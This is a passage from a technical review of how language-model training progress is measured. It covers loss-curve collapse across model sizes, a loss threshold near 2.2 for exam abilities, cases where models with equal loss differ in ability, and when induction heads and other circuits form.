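Φ(x) = [A + 1 / (S(x) + Q) + R × s(x)] / [A + 1 / (S(1) + Q) + R × s(1)]

A, Q and R are constants fitted to the data. The middle term shrinks as training continues. The last term represents noise and disappears if the learning rate reaches zero. The equation's form comes from the theory of convex functions, which are bowl-shaped. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, and using the same R for every model size is an additional assumption that doesn't come from the theory.

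Φ gives only the shape of the curve. To get actual losses, Bu and colleagues combine it with an ordinary scaling law that predicts the final loss from compute:

loss at x = (1 − Φ(x)) × offset + Φ(x) × predicted final loss

The offset replaces the floor, but it is chosen to make the curves line up as well as possible. Progress is also measured from a few hundred steps into the run, because the first steps follow a different pattern. Constants fitted to models with 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters predicted the whole loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5%. The average error was 0.16%, compared with 1.06% using the rescaling of Qiu and colleagues.

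### Finding faults and predicting the final loss

Developers can use a shared curve to check whether a run is healthy at each point. Bergsma and colleagues used one to investigate a fault in their 1.8-billion-parameter Celerity model, which was to train on 424 billion tokens. The smoothed loss visibly rose only after 90% of the run. When they compared it with the rescaled curve of the 500-million-parameter model, they found that the trouble had started near 60%, more than 100 billion tokens earlier, when the job restarted on a different allocation of hardware. The cause was a numerical error in the loss computation that occurred only at certain batch sizes per device. After the team fixed it and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, the run followed the shared curve closely.

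A run's final loss is unknown until the run ends, so it can't serve as the divisor during training. Bergsma and colleagues instead chose the divisor that best aligned the part of the run's loss curve from 25% to 50% of training with the smallest model's curve. That divisor is an estimate of the final loss, so developers can use it to choose settings. A developer trains a small model to the end with matching controls, trains the large model partway at each candidate setting, and keeps the setting with the lowest estimated final loss.

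They tested this on the choice of weight decay. After 30% of training, the method picked a setting with almost no loss penalty for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and it did the same for a 3.3-billion-parameter model after 10%. Picking whichever run was ahead at the time worked early on for the larger model but failed for the smaller one. When they varied the batch size in a 1.7-billion-parameter model without adjusting the weight decay, the method was better than picking the leading run only from 40% of training onward. Very large batches made the curves too noisy to align well.

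The largest test so far is on MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active for each token. Bu and colleagues fitted the shared curve to Microsoft's smaller models and to the first 3 of MAI-Base-2's 95 checkpoints, all from the first 23% of the run. They took the final-loss law from Microsoft's report. The forecast was off by 0.34% on average over the remaining checkpoints and by less than 0.3% at the end. This is impressive for an extrapolation to about 130 times as much compute, but they made the forecast after the run had finished. The error is also larger than it looks, because loss falls slowly at this scale. By Microsoft's formula, lowering the final loss by 0.3% would take about 13% more compute.

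Forecasting is harder without a family of matched runs. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave forecasters the first 20% of each of 682 public training runs and asked them to predict the rest. They scored each forecast from 0, for repeating the last observed value, to 1, for a perfect prediction. On smooth loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting method 0.62. Showing the language models related runs cut their error on loss curves by 39%. None of the methods could reliably tell in advance which runs would fail. This is consistent with the Celerity result, because the Celerity team found a fault from a departure that had already begun.

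### What the fraction leaves out

The fraction of training completed depends on where the run will end. A checkpoint at 100 billion tokens is 50% of the way through a 200-billion-token run, but only 25% if the developer decides to continue to 400 billion. If the learning rate falls throughout the run, the checkpoint also differs from the one that a run planned for 400 billion tokens would have produced at the same point, because its learning rate has already dropped further.

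If the batch size changes during a run, the fraction of training completed depends on whether it is measured in steps or tokens. When a run uses batches of 1 million tokens for the first half of its steps and 3 million for the second, it has processed only a quarter of its tokens at the halfway step. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) reports that loss curves from different models coincide on either measure, so either can work if it is used for every curve.

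Bergsma and colleagues kept the mixture of sources in the training text constant. They warn that their results may not hold when developers switch to different data late in training, as many now do, and suggest tracking the loss on a fixed held-out text in those cases.

Even within a well-matched family, models can differ in ability at the same fraction of their training runs. Halfway through training, the two models in the table above have losses of 2.58 and 2.15. By the same formula, the larger model passes the smaller one's final loss of 2.48 after about 3% of its run. If a skill appeared at that loss, the smaller model would gain it at the end of its run and the larger model near the start.

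Test scores of different-sized models can also fall on one curve. Bu and colleagues transformed and rescaled scores on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, and LAMBADA, in which it predicts a passage's last word, and the curves coincided. But each test needed its own transformation and offset, and the rescaling again removes the differences in final level. Two models at the same fraction have made a similar share of their own eventual progress on HellaSwag, measured on the transformed scale, but their actual scores can be far apart.

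## Exam scores that begin to rise at one value of the loss

Loss is a more promising way to tell when a model gains an ability than the fraction of training completed. The main evidence comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), in which models of different sizes scored about the same on a test whenever they had the same loss. On the hardest tests, all the models scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

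The team claimed this only for models that share a training corpus, a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and an architecture (the design of the network). Other experiments have found exceptions even among such models, and much larger exceptions between models trained on different text.

### Twelve tests plotted against loss

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, the two smaller ones on 3 trillion tokens each and the largest on 2.5 trillion. All three used the same four-to-one mixture of English and Chinese text and the same vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens. The team saved a checkpoint roughly every 43 billion tokens and tested each one on six kinds of task, each in both languages.

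When the team plotted each test's score against the training loss, the points from all three models fell on one curve. The table gives two correlations between loss and score. The rank correlation is −1 if a lower loss always goes with a higher score, and the linear correlation is −1 if the points also lie on a straight line.

| Task | English test | Rank | Linear | Chinese test | Rank | Linear |
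|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | TriviaQA | −0.996 | −0.994 | NLPCC-KBQA | −0.984 | −0.982 |
| Continuing a passage | HellaSwag | −0.996 | −0.994 | ClozeT | −0.986 | −0.985 |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | −0.977 | −0.963 | C3 | −0.988 | −0.993 |
| Ambiguous references | WinoGrande | −0.978 | −0.988 | CLUEWSC | −0.947 | −0.972 |
| Exams | MMLU | −0.804 | −0.903 | C-Eval | −0.831 | −0.884 |
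| School arithmetic | GSM8K | −0.975 | −0.874 | GSM8K-Chinese | −0.948 | −0.829 |

High correlations alone are weak evidence that the model sizes share one curve. Loss falls and scores rise in almost any training run, so the two would correlate strongly even if each size had its own slightly different curve. The comparison with compute is more convincing. When the team plotted the same scores against training compute, the three sizes fell on separate curves for most tests.

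The team also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens, each with a learning-rate schedule that ended when its training did. The finished models again fell on common curves, and their intermediate checkpoints followed the same trend with more scatter. This is mildly reassuring, because the noise in checkpoints taken at a high learning rate could have put them on a different curve.

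To see whether the pattern held elsewhere, Du and colleagues read losses and scores off the published plots for Meta's first LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters. Most points lay on one trend, but during the first 10% of its training tokens, while its loss was above 1.8, the 65-billion-parameter model scored worse than smaller models with the same loss. The team suggested that Meta had smoothed the plotted curves, which would displace the earliest points most, but they couldn't check this because Meta hadn't released the intermediate checkpoints. So a very large model may really be less able early in training than its loss implies. The Pythia models showed no such exception on six tests.

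### The threshold at 2.2

On eight of the twelve tests, scores rose from the start of training. On MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K and the Chinese translation of GSM8K, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose steadily. Guessing on MMLU gives 25%, because each question has four options.

Du and colleagues think MMLU scores began to rise later because MMLU is harder than RACE, whose scores rose from the start. RACE asks about a passage included in the prompt, while MMLU requires knowledge at the level of a school, university or professional exam. The multiple-choice format doesn't explain the delay, because both tests use multiple-choice exam questions.

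A threshold in loss would also explain why some abilities seemed to appear only in large models. When all models train on the same number of tokens, only those above a certain size reach the required loss. Under the original Chinchilla formula, a model needs about 2.5 billion parameters to reach a loss of 2.2 if it trains on 300 billion tokens, but about 1.2 billion if it trains on a trillion. These sizes are only illustrative because the formula was fitted to models trained on different text. The size required for an ability varies with the amount of training text.

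The evidence is weaker for the threshold than for the common curves. Only the three long runs got past the threshold, and none of the 28 smaller models did clearly better than guessing on the four hard tests. Du and colleagues couldn't check the result with Pythia or LLaMA, because the largest Pythia model is no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta hadn't published LLaMA's training curves for those tests. The four tests are also not independent, as one is a translation of another and the remaining two are similar exams. Du and colleagues did find turning points in three other tasks, from a large collection called BIG-Bench.

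### The same pattern in earlier models

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, had already found that models of different sizes in OPT, a family of open models from Meta, shared common curves of score against loss. They tested checkpoints of six models, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench. All six had trained on the same 300 billion tokens with the same tokenizer. They measured loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

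The average scores of the six models largely overlapped when plotted against perplexity on held-out text. Larger models scored higher at every point when compared at the same number of tokens or steps, but smaller models, apart from the smallest, scored higher at the same compute. The Chinchilla formula gives this order at equal compute for models early in training, if scores depend only on loss.

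Scores on six of the tasks had jumped suddenly between models of different sizes. On these tasks, scores rose sharply once perplexity fell below 8, which is a loss of 2.08. That is close to 2.2, but the two teams used different text and tokenizers, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

OPT models with the same perplexity still differed. Xia and colleagues combined the predictions of a 125-million-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter model to generate text that the small model found likely and the large one did not. The text was grammatical but often made little sense. During training, the smallest model got steadily better at predicting such text, while the larger ones got worse, in at least one case after improving at first. Perplexity on ordinary text was a poorer guide to how well a model predicted these passages. Also, the test scores that overlapped were averages over 74 tasks,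 and scores on individual tasks fluctuated much more.

### Whether the scoring creates the jump

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models show no sign of it and larger ones suddenly have it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that the suddenness might come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose an arithmetic answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. As the model's accuracy on each token rises steadily from 70% to 80% to 90%, the share of answers it gets right jumps from 3% to 11% to 35%.

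Du and colleagues therefore rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. One was the probability the model assigned to the correct option. It stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold and then rose, as accuracy did.

The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. This score improved before the threshold, but a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. With four options that are correct equally often, a model that always chooses A with certainty scores 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Going from 1.5 to 0.75 only means the model has stopped being overconfident. The models got below 0.75 only after the loss passed the threshold.

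This is a good answer for the two exams, but it doesn't settle the question for GSM8K, where the team reported only whether the final answer matched exactly. The objection is strongest for tests scored this way, so the GSM8K threshold could still be partly a product of the scoring.

Xia and colleagues sided with Schaeffer, because the tasks with sudden jumps improved smoothly when they looked at many checkpoints instead of a few finished models. They also measured the probabilities that the models assigned to the right and wrong options. Both rose through most of training, and the right options pulled ahead only near the end. A model can learn what a plausible answer looks like long before it can pick out the correct one. The gap between the right and wrong options is therefore the relevant measure for dating when a model can pass an exam, since the probability of the right answer text rises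 smoothly well before that gap opens.

Sudden changes can also appear under a continuous measure of error. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 2.4 million parameters on several interrupted number sequences, each marked with a label. When a label reappeared, the model had to resume the matching sequence, and they scored its predictions by squared error. The model learned to produce the first resumed value from the label alone much later than it learned to continue the sequence once it had seen one resumed value. They also found a similar gap in OLMo checkpoints on a translation task, where the models could continue a translation before they could reliably begin one. A single test can therefore combine skills that a model learns at different times.

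### Equal loss on the same training data

The strictest test of whether equal loss means equal ability is to compare two models that share a corpus, a tokenizer and an architecture. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a pair by changing only the optimizer. Normally, the training program averages the gradients from several small batches and then updates the model once. With Nexus, a copy of the model takes a tiny trial step after each small batch, each continuing from the last, and the program uses the copy's overall change as the direction for the real update. This favours updates that help with several kinds of text at once over updates that help with one at the expense of others.

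The table compares two models with about 3 billion parameters. The scores are percentages, MATH contains competition problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Measure | AdamW | AdamW with Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | 1.606 | 1.602 |
| GSM8K | 44.0 | 59.0 |
| MATH | 32.0 | 40.0 |
| HumanEval | 43.0 | 47.0 |
| MMLU | 47.8 | 48.9 |
| GPQA | 32.8 | 29.6 |
| Average of eight tests | 37.1 | 40.3 |

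The two models have practically the same loss, but the Nexus model scores 15 points higher on GSM8K. The mathematics and programming scores are all whole percentages, which suggests that the samples of questions were small, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. However, the Nexus model also correctly answered more than 95% of the GSM8K questions that the other model got right, so the difference is unlikely to be mostly luck.

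This result contradicts the strict form of the claim, but loss still works fairly well as a rough guide. Switching to the Muon optimizer lowered the loss by 0.029 and raised the average score by 2.3 points. At that rate, the 3.2 points gained from Nexus correspond to a further fall of about 0.04 in the loss. Chen and colleagues also designed Nexus to improve test scores at a given loss, and ordinary changes of optimizer settings may have much smaller effects. However, an average gap of this size can hide a much larger gap on one important skill, which is a risk for anyone who uses loss to measure progress.

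*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) had earlier reached a similar conclusion using artificial text. The team generated the text from known rules, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models until the loss was close to it. The models learned to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. To measure what the models had learned, the team trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity or fine-tuned the whole model on a new task.

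They found three ways to change these results while the loss stayed almost constant. Larger models did better than smaller ones, by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points depending on the dataset. Models also kept improving when training continued after the loss had levelled off. Finally, they trained a model with an extra objective designed to make it less useful for other tasks. Its loss was 3.206, compared with 3.204 for a normal model of the same size, but it was less accurate, scoring 83.1% against the normal model's 89.9% on one task and 42.3% against 49.2% on another.

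This is because loss depends only on a model's predictions, and models with very different internal workings can make the same predictions. Liu and colleagues showed this with an imaginary model that looks up the correct probabilities. It had the lowest possible loss, 3.196, but a classifier trained on its output reached only 71.2% and 39.7% on the same two tasks.

Du and colleagues reply that large language models are far from their lowest possible loss, and that they tested models by prompting, without further training. Both points are fair. Two models that make identical predictions must give the same answers to the same prompts, so the 2022 result does not contradict the claim about prompted scores. It does refute the stronger claim that models with equal loss will be equally good after fine-tuning.

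### Lower loss, worse after fine-tuning

Companies nearly always train a language model further before releasing it, for example to follow instructions. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that a longer first stage of training can make the final model worse. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on the same instruction data. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints improved on every test as training went on. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a science exam. Overall, it was about as good as the fine-tuned checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens.

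These checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had lower learning rates. To rule that out as the cause, the team trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and let the learning rate fall to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the finished weights. The more tokens a model had read, the more damage the noise did. The benefit of extra training outweighed this added fragility only up to a certain number of tokens. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect, and higher learning rates lowered that number.

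The decline may be specific to small models trained for a very long time. Springer and colleagues didn't see it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That model had read about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the 1-billion-parameter model. If the decline depends on tokens per parameter, a small, heavily trained model and a large, lightly trained one could have the same loss but respond quite differently to fine-tuning. This is an inference, because the team didn't compare models at equal loss. They did show that a lower loss doesn't guarantee a better model after fine-tuning, even within one run.

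*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that models with similar losses but different weight decay sometimes performed differently on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning, and that the model with the lower loss sometimes did worse. A company that tests only fine-tuned models for dangerous abilities therefore can't assume that the results will track the loss measured before fine-tuning.

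### Different training data

Models trained on different text can have the same loss and very different abilities. The clearest evidence comes from studies that predict a model's loss on one kind of text from its loss on another. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) introduced this method so that researchers who have already studied training on one dataset can predict results on another from only a few new runs. The usual formula is

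loss on text B ≈ K × (loss on text A − floor for A)^κ + floor for B

The floors are the lowest losses that models trained on the given data can reach on each text, and K and κ are fitted constants. If the same constants applied to all models, anyone could convert a loss on general text into a loss on exam answers.

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 6,000 checkpoints, changing one part of the training setup at a time. Model size, passage length and optimizer settings made almost no difference to the curve. The tokenizer usually made almost no difference either, once the team measured loss in bits per byte. Changing the training data shifted the curve a lot.

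The next table shows six of their models, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. Llama is a transformer, while Mamba has a substantially different design. FineWeb-Edu contains educational web pages, C4 contains general web pages, and The Pile contains text from many kinds of sources. The third column gives each model's average loss over the same five collections of text. The last two columns give the loss on the correct answers to test questions.

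| Training data | Architecture | Loss on general text | Loss on MMLU answers | Average over five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.51 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.46 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 5.04 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 5.33 | 4.78 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 both have a loss of 3.58 on general text. On the answers to MMLU questions, the FineWeb-Edu model has a loss of 2.24 and the C4 model has a loss of 5.33, so the FineWeb-Edu model typically gives each correct token about 22 times as much probability. The models trained on The Pile have the lowest loss on general text but do much worse on the tests than those trained on FineWeb-Edu. These are small models, and loss on the right answer is not an exam score. Still, differences this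 large make it very unlikely that a threshold found with one corpus would apply to another.

Architecture made less difference. Mamba and Llama models trained on the same data were close on average, but on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the two trained on FineWeb-Edu had losses of 5.27 and 5.73. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a paper on very deep networks, describes a clearer effect of architecture. A shallow, wide model had a significantly lower training loss than a deep, narrow one trained on the same 250 billion tokens, but did slightly worse on tests.

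The problem can also arise within one project when the text changes partway through training. In the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), test scores rose as the loss fell during the first stage of training. For the second stage, the developers tried three setups, and the lower the final training loss, the worse the model did on the tests. They suspect that the text in this stage was a poor match for the tests. Removing text about one subject, as in the experiments on withheld skills, can cause the same problem because it can delay a skill with little effect on the average loss.

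These results rule out extending the claim by Du and colleagues to models trained on different data. They don't contradict the claim itself, because Du and colleagues kept the corpus fixed and warned that losses from different corpora aren't comparable.

A more recent test again supports the narrower claim. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether two versions of the transformer, which differ in where they rescale the values passing through the network, have the same ability at the same loss. They trained models of 4 to 134 million parameters on the same data, and all the results fell on a common trend. They conclude that loss can stand in for ability as long as the data stays fixed. But they chose tests on which tiny models already show some skill, so the experiment does not test the threshold at 2.2. The Nexus experiment did not test for a threshold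 either, because it compared finished models.

### Sparse models

The largest gap in the evidence concerns mixture-of-experts models, also called sparse models. Du and colleagues and Xia and colleagues studied only dense models, and both say the relation might differ for sparse ones. Du's team also cites Tay and colleagues, who compared ordinary transformers with a sparse type called the Switch Transformer and found that models with equal loss could differ after fine-tuning.

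Sparse models may reason worse than dense models with the same loss. A sparse model can store facts in its many parameters, which helps it predict ordinary text and lowers its average loss. But it applies only a fraction of those parameters to each token, which may limit it on problems that need several steps of reasoning. If so, the claim would apply less well across architectures, but would still be as useful within a family of dense models. This matters in practice because many of the largest models, such as MAI-Base-2, are sparse.

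### Why 2.2 in one laboratory is not 2.2 in another

Loss per token depends on how long the tokens are. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a text of 1,000 bytes, so that each has a total loss of 550 nats. If the first model's tokenizer splits the text into 250 tokens, its loss is 2.2 nats per token. If the second model's tokenizer uses longer pieces and produces only 200 tokens, its loss is 2.75 nats per token. Both models score 0.79 bits per byte.

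Loss also depends on the mixture of text, because some kinds are easier to predict than others. One fifth of the tokens in the 2024 experiments were Chinese. On that mixture, a model with a loss of 2.1 on the English part and 2.6 on the Chinese part would have an overall loss of 2.2. On equal amounts of each, the same model would have a loss of 2.35. Laboratories that use different mixtures could therefore report different values for the loss at which MMLU scores start to rise.

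Loss values can differ greatly between laboratories. The 3-billion-parameter models in the Nexus experiment had losses of about 1.6, below the 1.69 that the original Chinchilla formula gives for an ideal predictor. The two teams measured loss on different text with different tokenizers, so the lower figure doesn't mean the Nexus models beat the ideal.

Du and colleagues suggest testing all models on the same public text and correcting for vocabulary size. This gives a reasonably good rough ranking. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), a 2024 study of 31 language models found a correlation of about −0.95 between bits per character and scores on 12 tests. Shared limits based on loss, which OpenAI proposed in November 2026, would need at least this much standardization.

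Measuring loss on a shared test text puts every model's loss in the same unit, but models with equal losses can still differ in ability. The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 had the same average loss on the same five collections of text, yet one was far better than the other at predicting the answers to exam questions. A developer who wants to use loss to estimate when an ability will appear therefore has to find the threshold for its own training data, by testing checkpoints from an earlier run, and find it again whenever the data changes.

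## Circuits that form after similar numbers of tokens

A rise in an exam score doesn't show what changed inside the model, so researchers have looked for simpler mechanisms that they can find in the network and whose formation they can date directly. The best known are induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the same passage. In two early studies, they formed after a few billion tokens at every model size, which suggested that tokens were the right unit for measuring when they form. Later experiments showed that the number of tokens needed depends on the batch size, and that models trained with different random seeds but otherwise identical setups learn some other skills at very different times.

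### How an induction head works

A transformer uses components called attention heads to relate each token to earlier ones. For each token, a head divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones, and copies information mainly from the tokens that get the most attention. A circuit is a small set of heads and other components that together perform one task.

Suppose a passage reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". An induction head makes "sat" more likely as the next word. This takes two heads in different layers:

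1. At every position, the first head copies in information about the previous token. The position of "sat" now holds a record that "cat" came just before it.
2. At the final "cat", the second head looks for a position with a record of "cat". It finds "sat" and raises the probability of that word.

The second head is the induction head. Its rule works for any pair of tokens, so researchers can test for it with a random sequence repeated twice. The prefix-matching score is the average share of a head's attention that goes to the token the rule predicts.

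Finding the circuit for a whole task takes more work. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when they replaced the signals outside it with signals from a different prompt.

### A few billion tokens at every size

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, or between 1 and 3 billion in a set of small models. For the large models this was perhaps 1–2% of the way through training.

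The models' use of context improved during the same period of training. The team measured how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. This gap grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there, whatever the model's size. The change caused a visible bump in the overall loss curve.

One-layer models never formed induction heads, because the mechanism needs two heads in sequence. When the team changed the design so that one layer was enough, one-layer models formed them too, and two-layer models formed them earlier. So when induction heads form depends on the architecture as well as on the amount of training text.

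Tigges and colleagues then followed several kinds of head through the Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

| Type of head | What it does | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Continues a repeated pattern | Soon after 2 billion tokens |
| Successor | Goes from "Thursday" to "Friday" | At about the same time |
| Name-mover | Copies the right name from earlier in the sentence | 2 to 8 billion tokens |
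| Copy-suppression | Makes words that have already appeared less likely | Over a similar period, at varying speeds |

The models learned the related tasks at about the same time as these heads appeared, or just after. Beyond a certain size, larger models learned no faster. On a task of choosing the right one of two names, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 billion and 12 billion learned about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model.

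Individual heads are poor measures of training progress after this early period, because they can change function. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at 30 billion, while the circuit as a whole kept working in the same way. Adding up the scores of all the heads doesn't fully solve the problem, because the total for successor heads eventually fell even though the models did no worse on the task that uses them.

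The Pythia models all use the same batch size, so 2 billion tokens and step 1,000 are the same point in training, and comparing the models can't show whether the timing of circuit formation depends on tokens or steps. The 2022 study has nearly the same limitation, because its large models all trained on about 1 million tokens per step for the first 2.15 billion tokens. The agreement between the two studies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because their batch sizes differed by only a factor of two.

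The timings are also rough. Olsson and colleagues had at most 15 checkpoints for each large model, mostly at step numbers that doubled each time, and Pythia's checkpoints around this point are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000. Timing differences of less than a factor of two between model sizes could easily go unnoticed.

### Separating steps from tokens

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) varied the batch size and the passage length separately in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained two-layer models with 50 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of web text, and counted the onset as the point where the best head's prefix-matching score first turned upwards. The table gives averages over three random seeds, converted from the logarithms in the paper.

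| Passages per batch | Tokens per passage | Steps at onset | Tokens at onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 426 million |

The number of steps and the number of tokens before onset both vary with the number of tokens per step. From the top row to the bottom, the steps fall by a factor of 25 and the tokens rise by a factor of 20. Between the first two rows, quadrupling the tokens per step increases the tokens before onset by only a third. Between the last two, the same change barely affects the number of steps but more than triples the tokens. The critical batch size predicts this pattern.

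Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula to 35 models, including larger ones of their own and six from Pythia. With B passages per batch and C tokens per passage, it reads:

steps at onset = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

tokens at onset = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

When the number of passages per batch doubles, the onset comes after 23% fewer steps but 55% more tokens. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, though the estimate is uncertain enough that a tenfold increase in size might mean anywhere from a quarter fewer steps to a third more.

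The formula works well within the range it was fitted to. For Pythia it gives about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens, which is reasonable for the start of a rise that others date to 2 billion. It does worse outside that range, as with the small models of Olsson and colleagues, which had passages of 8,192 tokens and about 128 passages per batch. For these the formula gives 0.37 billion tokens, well below the observed 1 to 3 billion. Those passages are four times as long as any in the fit, and the learning rate in that study was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens, which probably delayed the formation of the heads. Aoyama and colleagues used the same peak learning rate at every batch size, so their exponents might change if they retuned it for each one.

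They also varied how many passages contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition made the heads stronger and made them form faster once they had started, but had no significant effect on the onset. With too little repetition, the heads never formed. In text generated from the statistics of real word pairs, a tenth of the tokens in part of each passage were repeats of earlier ones. Heads formed if a repeated token had the same successor as before at least 30% of the time, but not if it had the same successor 20% of the time or less. For forming these heads, no amount of training on text with so little repetition is equivalent to 2 billion tokens of ordinary text.

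### Runs that differ only in their seed

The random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training text, has little effect on when induction heads form. In the experiments in the table, the standard deviation of their onset across seeds was between 2% and 16%.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine more copies of each of the five smallest Pythia models, which have 14 to 410 million parameters. With the originals, that makes ten runs per size. In all of them, accuracy on easy tests began to improve at around step 1,000, and only two of the fifty runs were clear outliers. The team concluded that basic functions emerge at a consistent stage of training regardless of size or seed.

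In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the same fifty runs and found much less consistency. They gave each model a single prompt, such as a string of digits followed by all but the last digit of the same string, and looked for the first checkpoint at which the model gave the right answer the highest probability. Onset times varied widely between seeds. At the smaller sizes, some runs learned the copying task partway through training and others still hadn't learned it after 300 billion tokens. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average. But even at 410 million, only seven of the ten runs could solve every variant the team tried.

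In each run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next, as certain heads went from spreading their attention evenly to focusing on the relevant tokens. To test whether the change in attention caused the jump, the team took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier checkpoint mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

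The two studies of these runs conflict less than they seem to. Van der Wal and colleagues looked at when average scores began to rise, while Baherwani and colleagues looked at single prompts and found that the onset differed between prompts even within one task and one run. Averaging over many prompts hides much of that variation. The skill also mattered. Completing a repeated word, which needs only an induction head, came early even in small models, whereas copying a whole string came later and less reliably. We therefore can't assume that rarer skills form as consistently as induction heads do. All of these models have fewer than a billion parameters, and the larger ones learned more reliably, so onset may vary less at the sizes that companies train.

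A developer who sees a skill appear at one point in a training run can't assume it will appear at the same point in the next. If runs differ only by chance, the probability that the next run gains the skill earlier than all k previous runs is 1/(k + 1), which is 1/2 after one run and 1/11 after ten. Even if all ten runs gain the skill, the next one may not, because ten successes in a row are still plausible when as many as a quarter of runs fail. A sound forecast gives a range of points in training at which the skill may appear and a probability that it doesn't appear before training ends.

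Chance can also distort comparisons between model sizes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained to add numbers fell into two groups at many sizes, only one of which could handle longer sums than those in training. With one seed per size, the skill could appear to improve smoothly with scale or to jump suddenly, depending on the seeds.

The order in which models learn skills seems more stable than the point in training at which they learn each one. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 91 simple tasks. The models had 410 million to 13 billion parameters and came from families trained on different data. The team ranked the tasks by when each model first passed a fixed accuracy, and the rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.81. Copying came first, and multistep arithmetic was among the last.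 Part of this agreement may come from the hardest tasks, since the team grouped all the tasks a model never learned at the end of its ranking. The order was not consistent across models when the team instead counted a task as learned once a model reached a fraction of its own best score.

### Single predictions that improve in bursts

If models learn particular skills suddenly, we need to explain why the overall loss curve is smooth. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* used a synthetic task to show how sudden drops at different times can add up to a smooth curve. The team also tested this on real text in more than 110 training runs. The longest run trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, and the largest models, with about 6 billion parameters, were trained on 10 billion tokens.

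At each checkpoint of the long run, the team recorded the loss on every token of a fixed held-out text. They then fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to each token's history:

loss at time t = final level + Δ × [1 − σ(λ × (t − τ))], where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

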